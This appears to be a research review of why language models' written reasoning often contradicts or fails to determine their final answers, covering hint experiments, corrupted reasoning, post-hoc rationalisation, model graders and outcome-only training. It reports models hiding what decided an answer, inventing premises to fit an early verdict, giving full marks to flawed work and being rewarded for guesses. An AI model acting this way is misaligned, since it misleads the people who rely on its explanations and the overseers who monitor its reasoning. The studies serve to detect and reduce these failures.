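The nonsense names make it harder for a model to rely on its memory of familiar operators. For comparison, the researchers included familiar ones such as AND and XOR (True when exactly one input is True), and ZENT, which is XOR under an invented name. They tested five models at depths from 1 to 10, on up to 8,100 problems each.

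Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors at depth 7. In every one, all seven steps were correct and the final value was True, but the model answered "False". A second run with a different random seed produced 34 errors with the same pattern. On chains that mixed operators, 17 of Claude's 19 errors had correct steps and a wrong answer.

They then gave Claude a template that forced it to look up each step in the table, write down the result and state the final answer on the last line. With this template it made no errors on 300 problems.

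Other models did not share this weakness. OpenAI's o3-mini still answered at least 99% of problems correctly at depth 10. GPT-4o did poorly on some problems at depth 2, but this was because it often gave a one-word answer with no reasoning. In a small follow-up on the operator TARN, it was right 33% of the time, and 100% of the time when the researchers asked it to show its work. Its one-word errors are not contradictory verdicts, because they came with no reasoning to contradict.

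#### Does length explain the errors?

The researchers suggest that at depth 7 the chain becomes too long for Claude to extract the answer reliably. Claude made no such errors at depth 8, and they propose that this is because it switches to a more cautious strategy on longer problems. This explanation is possible, but it fits the rest of the evidence poorly.

If length were the problem, Claude should sometimes have declared "True" when the steps gave False, but it never did. XOR and ZENT need exactly the same steps, yet at depth 7 Claude made no errors on XOR and ten on ZENT. Only the name differs, so neither length nor logic can explain the difference. The researchers concluded from their wider comparison that the name alone did not matter, but this result suggests that it sometimes did.

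A tendency to answer "False" explains the direction of the errors better. It might also explain why Claude made no errors on BLIF at depth 7. A chain of BLIF operations is True only if the first variable is True and all the others are False. With the eight variables at depth 7, that is one of 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Unless the researchers balanced the answers, a model that always answered "False" would have been right almost every time. The tendency doesn't explain the XOR result, though, because XOR comes out True as often as ZENT does.

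#### Did the answer come before the steps?

The standard prompt told models to answer with only "True" or "False", but Claude's wrong responses were about 348 tokens long. Claude may have written "False" first and then worked through the problem. In that case the steps could not have affected the answer, and the experiment would show only that Claude sometimes guesses wrongly and then explains correctly. If "False" came last, Claude contradicted a correct value it had already written, which would be much more surprising.

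The researchers describe the errors as a failure to extract the answer from the reasoning, which assumes that Claude wrote the steps before the answer. But the length of the responses, the direction of the errors and the success of the template fit either order. The template's success gives some reason to suspect that the answer came first. Claude's steps were already correct in all 31 cases, so the template can't have fixed the errors by improving the steps. The template also moved the answer to the last line, which would fix errors caused by answering too early.

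The researchers gave GPT-4o a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a final answer, but only at depths 2 and 5. If Claude received the same prompt at depth 7 and the errors disappeared, the order of the response would be the likely cause. If the errors persisted, Claude would be contradicting steps it had already written.

When asked to review its 31 wrong answers in the self-correction probe, Claude corrected all of them, so it could get the right answer once the steps were in its context. But if "False" originally came before the steps, the probe was also Claude's first chance to answer after seeing them. In that case both accounts predict success, and the probe doesn't settle the question.

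The other check varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable one. The errors were stable from 0 to 1, so they were not just the result of random sampling. Since they occurred even at 0, "False" must have been the most probable answer when the model wrote it. The check doesn't show why. The researchers attribute the errors to a structural property of writing one token at a time, but o3-mini also writes this way and didn't have this problem.

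Some errors in the experiment were caused by the token limit. With a limit of 256 tokens per response, GPT-4o scored only 44% on ZENT problems at depth 5, compared with 98% on XOR. When the researchers raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, the ZENT score rose to 100%. Under the lower limit, the model had run out of tokens before finishing. An evaluator who doesn't check for this could mistake an unfinished response for correct reasoning with a wrong answer.

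### Choosing the wrong button

In the next experiment, the model had to calculate before it answered. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used a game called a multi-armed bandit. The player has 50 button presses to collect as much reward as possible, and each button gives a random reward around an unknown average. On each press, the player must choose between the button with the best record so far and an untried one that might be better.

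One standard strategy, the upper confidence bound or UCB algorithm, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*).

Here *t* is the number of steps so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the player learns more about the button. For an untried button *n* is zero, so the algorithm treats the score as infinite and tries that button before repeating any other.

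Schmied and colleagues instructed Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and then choose accordingly. They counted a rationale as correct if its top-scoring button matched the true one, because the model's arithmetic was often only approximate. Over 64 games of 50 presses, 87% of the rationales were correct. After a correct rationale, however, the model chose the best button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper is not entirely consistent about these figures. Its introduction gives 64% for the greedy choices, and an appendix gives 89% for the correct rationales.)

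In one response, the model gave blue a score of 1.17, green a score of 1.47 and every untried button an infinite score. The algorithm therefore required an untried button, but the model wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. It then added that the untried buttons were a high priority but that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try", although the algorithm has no such exception.

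Schmied and colleagues counted a choice as greedy only if at least one button remained untried. Once the model had tried every button, the best of the tried buttons was the best button overall, so they counted that choice as optimal. In every greedy error, therefore, the model pressed a button it had already tried when it could have pressed an untried one, which the algorithm scores as infinite. When the researchers had Gemma2 27B try every button at the start of the game, it performed nearly as well as the algorithm.

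This contradiction rate is far higher than the 2.74% that Wang and colleagues found on questions about images. In the bandit game, the rule seems to conflict with a strong tendency to choose whatever has earned high rewards, so we can infer little from the rate about tasks without that conflict. Gemma2 27B is a modest model by current standards. Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any.

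### Walking into a wall

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in a maze. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it received the full map, wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down.

The researchers examined three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. In all three cases, when they asked it separately whether the square in that direction was blocked, it correctly reported that it was. The report and the move came from different responses, so these are not strictly contradictory verdicts. A direct question may also draw out information that the model did not use when it chose its move. The three cases were chosen because they were failures, so they can't show how common the problem is.

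To measure the gap more broadly, Okcu and colleagues estimated two things from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One was where the model represented itself as being on the map, and the other was how much it valued each position it could move to. They defined the belief-action gap as

*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*a*′)] − E[*g*(*a*)].

In this formula, *a* is the chosen move, *g* is the estimated value of the position that a move leads to, and E is the average over the positions where the model might think it is. The gap is zero if the model made the best move by its own estimated beliefs and values. The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning to 0.268 after it reasoned. Writing out the reasoning seems to have made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs.

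However, these estimates are rough, and errors in them could account for part of the measured gap. After the model had reasoned, the researchers could recover its exact location only 13.1% of the time, and their estimated values predicted only 45.2% of its moves in new positions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Why the last step fails

These experiments suggest three possible causes: the model settles on an answer too early, it falls back on a default answer, or its conclusion has too little influence on what it writes next. More than one could affect the same response.

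#### Early commitment

To find when the model settled on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points, made it choose immediately, and noted when its choice stopped changing. In the median decision, this happened 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the reasoning also explicitly stated a commitment to the move, the forced choice had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

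The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled on one, so it was not simply justifying its initial guess. But these changes seldom followed a correction in what it reported about the map, since the accuracy of its reports changed only 14 times across 682 changes of move. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a bad one, everything it reported about its current situation was still correct.

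Early commitment can explain why a model's answer is wrong, but something else has to explain why its reasoning stayed right. A model that decides early to fail an essay could then miscount the sources, which would make its feedback wrong but consistent. The feedback is contradictory only if the model commits to "fail" and still counts three sources correctly.

Models can also go wrong by abandoning a right answer. *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar interruption test with Google's Gemma 4 12B on 1,198 multiple-choice questions. On 14.9% of them, the model gave the right answer at some point in its reasoning but finished with a wrong one. Some of these right answers may have been lucky guesses, and the post's stricter count gives 4.3%. The final answers may also have agreed with the reasoning just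 before them, so they are not necessarily contradictory verdicts. The results still show that making a model reason for longer isn't a reliable fix.

#### A default answer

If a model falls back on a default, its errors should mostly be of one kind. This was clearly so in the logic problems, where all 31 of Claude's errors were "False" when the correct answer was "True". In the bandit game, most errors favoured a familiar button over an untried one.

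The maze results are weaker evidence. When the model ended up moving right, it had given that move a 66% probability before it began to reason. The figure was 37% when it moved left and 14% when it moved up or down. The model may be biased towards moving right, but right may also have been the obvious choice on those maps.

A default explains which wrong answer the model gives, but not why correct reasoning overrides the default in one case and not in another. Claude correctly answered "True" on many other logic problems, including all the depth-7 XOR problems whose answer was True.

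#### A weak link between conclusion and answer

The remaining possibility is that the model reaches the right conclusion but the conclusion has little effect on its answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between a model's internal activations and its written responses. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, whose responses flagged only 65 (45%) of the 144 cases that involved a medical hazard. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, and it ranked a hazardous case above a benign one 98.2% of the time.

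The information needed to spot the hazards was therefore present in the model, although it often had no effect on the response. But a classifier trained on doctors' labels can pick out information that the model never uses. The two percentages also measure different things, so the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues calculate between them has no clear meaning. And a response that never mentions a hazard doesn't contradict itself.

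The games provide some evidence that the error does not occur between the conclusion and the final answer. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at the last point they tested in its reasoning, the move it chose matched its actual move in all 1,276 decisions. In the bandit example, the final action also matched the sentence before it, which named green as the highest-scoring button. That sentence contradicted the scores above it, so in that response, at least, the error occurred when the model drew its conclusion from the evidence.

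#### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should produce a different pattern of errors, which a teacher or developer can look for in a grading system. The table shows the patterns expected for the essay rule. These predictions follow from the definitions of the causes, and experiments have tested only some of the predictions so far.

| Cause | Pattern to expect | Change that should reduce the errors |
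|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | The model already prefers "fail" before it has counted the sources | Ask for the verdict only after the count and the rule |
| Default answer | Nearly all contradictory verdicts are "fail", and few are "pass" | Ask whether the essay "needs revision", so that the same decision requires a different word |
| Weak link | Errors go in both directions and increase as more text separates the count from the verdict | Have the model restate the count and the rule immediately before the verdict |

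These changes can show which cause is more likely, but only experiments that alter the written reasoning can show whether the model used it. The changes also don't show where a default or an early commitment comes from, though outcome-only training is one possible source.

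## Tests of whether the written reasoning produces the answer

If the count of three sources and the two-source rule had determined the verdict on the student's essay, the student would have passed. The model gave a "fail", so its written reasoning may not have influenced the verdict at all, but the contradiction alone can't show whether it did. Agreement between the reasoning and the verdict can't show this either, as with the model that passed an essay for its length.

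To test whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer, researchers change the question, the reasoning or the model's internal activations. Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions, arithmetic or factual comparisons, so they apply to grading only by analogy.

### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers can add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits this method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 biased their prompts with cues such as an answer from a supposed expert. The models shifted their answers towards the bias, but gave other reasons in their chains of thought and never mentioned it.

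In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates in the two earlier models don't hold for reasoning models in general.

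The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies.

In grading, the hint might be a note from a previous marker. If the note changes the verdict to "pass" and the feedback mentions only the three sources, the feedback is consistent and a reader could not detect the note's influence from it. That influence may be easier to detect in the model's activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), classifiers trained on activations at the end of the reasoning were better than a monitor that read the reasoning at distinguishing answers that depended on a hint from answers the model would have given anyway. The margin was wide for Qwen and Gemma models and smaller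 for Llama.

However, a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the verdict. The marker's note might prompt the model to recount the sources, and the new count might then determine the verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

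A more direct test is to change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut off the chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there and then asked for the answer.

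The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest science set, accuracy was 96% with or without reasoning, so the model may have produced its answer without using the reasoning, or the reasoning may have led to the same answer.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between the two tests. Cutting the reasoning shows whether the model needs it, while inserting an error shows whether the reasoning constrains what follows. A model that can grade an essay without written reasoning might still follow a wrong count inserted into its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this distinction. By their summary measure, inserted mistakes changed answers more than cuts did on all eight sets.

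One test replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model the same amount of text to process but no content. Accuracy was no higher than when the model answered directly. Another test reworded the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the original wording. Where reasoning helped, the benefit seems to have come from its content, not from extra computation or exact phrasing.

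Neither cutting nor corrupting checks whether the answer agrees with the reasoning. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The altered reasoning seems to have influenced the answer, although the answer didn't follow from it. (Nor was 4.67% the closest option, as the paper implies, since 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%.)

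#### Editing the text overstates the effect

When a researcher edits a reasoning step and the answer changes, the model may only be reacting to the new text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests for this with chains of made-up facts. A simple version might state that Blick's friend is Tavo and Tavo's rival is Sorn, then ask for the rival of Blick's friend. The model writes "Tavo" as its first step and "Sorn" as its answer.

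They intervened in three stages:

1. Change one fact, so that Blick's friend is now Mera, and record the model's activations as it writes "Mera".
2. Return to the original problem and substitute those activations where the model wrote "Tavo", without changing the text.
3. Check whether the answer switches to Mera's rival, whom the prompt also names.

With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer switched as predicted in 76.9% of 851 interventions. Substituting the activations at a random place switched it as predicted in only 11.3%. Editing the visible text of the same steps instead switched the answer in 88.2% of cases. Text editing therefore gave a higher estimate of the reasoning's influence, and the gap was largest, about 20 points, on the easiest problems.

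The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps, especially in long problems. Its rate under the activation test fell from 68.4% with two steps to 29.7% with six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. By contrast, Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight sets. Their larger model could answer many of those questions without reasoning, but looking up a chain of invented names is harder without it.

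The main limitation for contradictory verdicts is that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only runs in which the model answered correctly in the required format. This excluded runs with correct steps and a wrong answer, the kind most like the failed essay.

### Changing the last digits of a calculation

An experimenter can also produce a contradictory answer on purpose. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the results at the end of its calculations, leaving the steps before each result unchanged. They then gave the altered reasoning to models as their "previous thought".

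In one case, the problem was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, and the researchers changed one digit of the product. The model worked through the multiplication again and reached this final sum:

159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082 = 159,973,389,714,262.

Both numbers on the left are right, but the total is a million too high and matches the altered product from the notes. The model had written everything it needed for the correct answer but copied the wrong answer instead.

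Cui and colleagues scored this effect as

*r* = *D*ₜ / (2*D*ₜ − *D*ₘ),

where *D*ₜ is the number of altered digits and *D*ₘ is the number of them that reappear in the model's answer. A score of 0.5 means that none reappeared, and 1 means that all did. On six word problems with one digit altered, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.5. Telling the models that the earlier thinking was wrong and that they should ignore it didn't reliably help. Kimi and Doubao stayed at 1, and o3-mini got worse, rising to 0.75. With only six problems, these scores can't support a ranking of the models.

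The experiment shows that a model can use its written reasoning and still give an answer that contradicts part of it. Here the notes caused the error, because the model followed a stated result instead of the steps that should have produced it. A grader might do the same if its notes correctly counted three sources but then included a stray line such as "requirement not met". However, the altered notes came from the prompt, and a model may treat text it is given differently from reasoning it is still writing.

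### When the answer comes first

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, deliberately had models answer before they reasoned. Their method, called MATCHA, looks for small changes to a question that spoil the reasoning but leave the correct answer in place. The program inserts random tokens into the question, then replaces some of them to increase

*L* = *L*_reasoning − *λL*_answer.

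The two terms measure how much the reasoning and the answer differ from the originals, and *λ* adjusts for their different lengths. One AI judge checks that the question still means the same thing, and another checks whether the reasoning has become wrong.

In Jiang and colleagues' example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 16 and explained it correctly. After the program added fragments such as "amps-bal" to the question, the model still answered 16, but then counted "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with 2 balloons, reached 18 and noted the mismatch. Jiang and colleagues found that multi-step problems and commonsense questions were more vulnerable than logic problems.

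MATCHA takes such cases as evidence that answers and reasoning are only loosely connected. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model answered before writing its reasoning, so the written reasoning could not have influenced the answer. The balloon question also became ambiguous, and the reading with a fourth person isn't absurd. MATCHA does show that an explanation written after a verdict can be unreliable even when the verdict is right, which matters for any grading system that asks for the score first.

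The maze experiments suggested that a model often settles on an answer internally partway through its reasoning, but it can also do so before it writes any. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's eventual answer from its activations before the chain of thought began. When they steered the activations towards a different answer, the model often switched to it. When they steered towards a wrong answer, the model invented false premises to support it in some responses. In others, it gave true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and a considerable share of responses had both faults.

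The failed essay contains true premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The steering experiment is therefore the most direct evidence that an early commitment can cause this kind of error. It also shows that the same commitment can produce coherent feedback with invented evidence, which a check for contradictions would miss.

#### A grader that checks only the answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found a related problem when models grade solutions. They asked six leading models to grade mathematics solutions with the right final answer but an obvious flaw in the reasoning, such as a missing step or steps in scrambled order. The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but GPT-5.4 recognised only 47.9% of the flawed solutions as flawed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised 78.6%.

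In one case, GPT-5.4 noted that the steps in a student's solution were scrambled and called the order "not ideal", but gave full marks. The instructions counted scrambled steps as a flaw. To find out what determined such grades, Sun and colleagues tested three smaller open models with the same weakness. When they replaced the activations for the solution's correct final answer with those for an incorrect one, verdicts flipped. The grade depended heavily on whether the final answer was right, even though the written evaluations discussed the student's steps.

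### Asking the question both ways round

The experiments described so far change the question, the reasoning or the model. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, instead asked models ordinary questions in pairs, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer should be "yes".

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 responses. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200. In many of these responses, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument supports the answer it accompanies, but comparing hemispheres again would have led to "yes" on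 the second question.

They tested 15 leading models and one base model on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The table gives the nine models with the highest rates. It also shows how many of the unfaithful pairs involved "answer flipping", where the model reasons the same way about both questions but fails to reverse its answer.

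| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Share of these with answer flipping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 31.7% |

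The other seven were below 0.5%. They included DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning at 0.04% or 0.25%, depending on how much reasoning it could write. All of these models are now old.

Answer flipping is the pattern closest to a contradictory verdict. In one response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that Newport County is on Rhode Island's eastern coast and that Belknap County lies west of that coast, then answered that Belknap is not west of Newport. The paper's text describes flipping as less common than other patterns, but in its figures flipping appears in more than half of the unfaithful pairs for five of the nine models above. These shares are rough because an AI judge assigned the patterns with only moderate reliability.

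#### A bias or a different memory?

The coherent arguments are harder to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "yes" when asked whether the novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, and also when asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer than *The Great Hunt*. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages in both cases, but usually put *The Great Hunt* at more than 800 pages in the first case and about 600 in the second. A bias towards "yes" could have led the model to adjust the page count. Alternatively, the question's wording may have affected which page count the model recalled, and the written reasoning may then have produced the answer from that count.

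Arcuschin and colleagues favour the bias as the explanation. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the models changed their argument without changing their facts, so a difference in recall can't explain those cases. Llama 3.3's activations before it began to reason also predicted about two thirds of the variation in how often it answered "yes" to different types of question. Neither finding rules out a difference in recall for the median of 52% of pairs in which only the facts changed.

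### Consistency and causation together

Outside experiments, people usually see only that the reasoning and the answer disagree. In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all found cases of this in their reasoning models. According to Slashdot's summary of the article, *Anthropic, OpenAI and Others Discover AI Models Give Answers That Contradict Their Own Reasoning* (2025), the research organisation METR had identified a case in which Claude disagreed with a coding technique in its chain of thought and then recommended it to the user as "elegant". The example shows an inconsistency, but not whether the criticism influenced the recommendation.

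Consistency and causation are separate properties, so four combinations are possible:

| | The reasoning influenced the answer | The reasoning did not influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer are consistent | The model names Tavo, then Tavo's rival, and replacing its activations for Tavo changes the answer to match | A marker's note decides the verdict, and the feedback justifies it with a correct count of the sources |
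| Reasoning and answer are inconsistent | Correct steps lead to one product, but the model copies a wrong product from its notes | The model answers 16, then writes reasoning that reaches 18 |

A reader can tell from a single response which row it belongs in, but not which column. Cutting or corrupting the reasoning helps identify the column, though these tests record only whether the answer changed, so the row remains unknown. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's activation test also separates the columns, but they selected correct answers, which excludes most of the bottom row. Hints mainly expose cases in the top-right cell, where the reasoning is coherent but omits what decided the answer. Paired questions may reveal more of these cases, along with flipped answers, which belong in the bottom row but could be in either column. Cui and colleagues' altered digits produce cases in the bottom-left cell.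 MATCHA covers only the right-hand column because the answer always comes before the reasoning.

The failed essay belongs in the bottom row, but its column is hard to determine. A text edit is informative only if it should change the verdict. Changing "three sources" to "one source" won't help, because the model should then fail the essay, as it already has. A researcher could instead delete the rationale and ask for the verdict again. If the model now passes the essay, something in the rationale probably pushed it towards "fail". If it still fails it, the rationale wasn't necessary for that verdict but might still have reinforced it.

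### Useful evidence without a full account

Some researchers think these experiments set the wrong standard. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that most safety analyses may not need reasoning that accurately reports every step of the model's thinking. It proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan, rather than as an account of how the model thinks. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, some of the work has to appear there, even if the model leaves out other influences. The results on AQuA and on chains of invented facts support this, because the answers often depended on the written steps.

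The argument applies more to some kinds of reasoning than to others. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when users prompt an ordinary model to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Feedback written for a student has the same problem, because it is meant to justify the grade to a reader.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. A teacher who finds a contradiction in the feedback has good reason to regrade the essay, whatever caused the contradiction. Coherent feedback is much weaker support for the grade, because a model can write it for a grade it reached some other way.

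The scratchpad argument is also weakest for simple tasks. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. Counting an essay's sources and comparing the total with two is a very short task, so a current model may have little need to write anything down before it decides.

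## What training on final answers does to consistency

Training that rewards only the final answer can teach a model to give answers that its own reasoning doesn't support. Researchers have measured this mostly in small models that answer questions about images. Inconsistency rose in most of their experiments, and rewards for consistency usually reduced it. It is less clear whether those rewards make a model use its reasoning or only teach it to write reasoning that fits the answer.

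### How a contradictory answer earns full reward

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning derives *X* = −11, but its boxed final answer is 10. Because 10 is correct, the response earns the full reward. Jia and colleagues calculated advantages as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but from eight responses to each question. Each advantage applies to both the reasoning and the answer.

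Suppose four of the eight responses answer 10 and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each of the four has an advantage of +1. The response that derived −11 gets the same +1 as the three that derived 10. If one of the other four correctly derived 10 but wrote 12 in the box, its advantage is −1, and training discourages its correct steps along with its wrong answer. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this penalty on sound reasoning also contributes to inconsistency between reasoning and answers.

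In this example the reward is the same with or without the contradiction, but on questions the model can't solve, the reward can favour contradictory answers. An answer that follows from wrong reasoning is usually wrong and gets no reward, while a guess among four options is rewarded a quarter of the time. A model that abandons its reasoning on hard questions will therefore get more reward than one that follows it.

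Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, write the share of right answers that come from flawed reasoning as

*P*(flawed | right) = *P*(flawed and right) / [*P*(flawed and right) + *P*(sound and right)].

A model might, for example, reason soundly to the right answer on 40% of questions and guess on the rest. With four options, its guesses are right on 60% × 1/4 = 15% of all questions, so 15/55, or 27%, of its rewarded answers come from guessing. With two options, as in a pass-or-fail grade, the share is 30/70, or 43%. When the answer is a number the model must supply, the share is close to zero.

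When Wang and colleagues trained a model on geometry problems, its accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points if it had to supply the answer, but by only 5.6 points if it chose from a list. Their multiple-choice examples include wrong reasoning followed by the correct option.

### Inconsistency during training

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that takes images and text, on a collection of image questions called ViRL. They tested it during training on 2,500 questions, 500 from each of five benchmarks. A judge model extracted the conclusion of the reasoning and compared it with the answer in the box. Besides ordinary accuracy, the researchers report three measures:

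- The inconsistency rate is the share of responses whose reasoning doesn't support the final answer.
- The correct-but-inconsistent rate is the share of all responses that have the right answer but whose reasoning doesn't support it.
- Reliability-conditioned accuracy is accuracy minus the correct-but-inconsistent rate, so it counts only right answers that the reasoning supports.

The inconsistency rate rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140, the end of training. Accuracy rose from 49.0% before training to 53.6%, but the correct-but-inconsistent rate also rose, from 1.7% to 6.2%. Reliability-conditioned accuracy therefore hardly moved:

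- Before training: 49.0 − 1.7 = 47.3%.
- After training: 53.6 − 6.2 = 47.4%.

Almost all of the net gain in accuracy consisted of right answers that the reasoning didn't support. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this. Reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, so stopping training then would have produced a more dependable model.

About two thirds of the inconsistent responses at the end of training had wrong answers, although outcome-only training never rewards a wrong answer. Guessing could explain this, since a model that ignores its reasoning and picks one of four options will usually be wrong. Jia and colleagues describe similar behavior on multiple-choice questions, where the model reached one answer in its reasoning and then boxed a different letter or the nearest available option.

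Guessing is a weaker explanation for inconsistency on questions without options. Inconsistency rose from 1.8% to 14.7% on those questions and from 5.9% to 20.4% on multiple-choice questions. When there were no options, the model more often derived one result and then boxed a different number without deriving it.

#### When inconsistency didn't rise

Outcome-only training doesn't always make a model less consistent, and its effect seems to depend heavily on the training questions. Jia and colleagues gave the same starting model outcome-only training on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems without images, and tested it on the same image questions. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, and inconsistency fell from 5.0% to 3.4%.

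The judge flagged at most 0.4% of sampled responses as inconsistent during training on GSM8K, compared with 6.2% to 10.8% during training on ViRL. GSM8K answers are numbers that the model has to work out, so guesses rarely earn a reward, and training can reinforce contradictory responses only if some of them earn a reward. But the two datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and the use of images, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

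The comparison also makes the size of the main result somewhat less certain. In this second experiment, inconsistency after training on ViRL was 8.2%, less than half the 19% in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

#### How reliable the labels are

Another model supplied nearly all the consistency labels in these studies. Jia and colleagues' judge wasn't given the images, so when the options appeared only in the picture, it sometimes wrongly marked a response as inconsistent for describing an option in words and then giving its letter. It also wrongly marked some responses that briefly acknowledged a change of answer. The researchers found these errors by inspecting cases but give no overall error rate.

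The studies that measured inconsistency during training also used small models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters and nearly all from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. Jia and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model was less inconsistent than one with 3 billion, though both became more inconsistent during training. That comparison is weak evidence about the much larger models that people now use for grading.

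### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected about 719,000 responses from four Qwen models at early, middle and late stages of training. The models worked on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles, and GPT-5 labelled whether each response's reasoning and final answer were consistent. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew. When the two disagreed, the final answer was right more often than the answer the reasoning implied.

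In one test case, a model was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. It reasoned that the cone looked smaller and was therefore farther away, and concluded that the trailer was closer, but it answered "traffic cone", which was correct.

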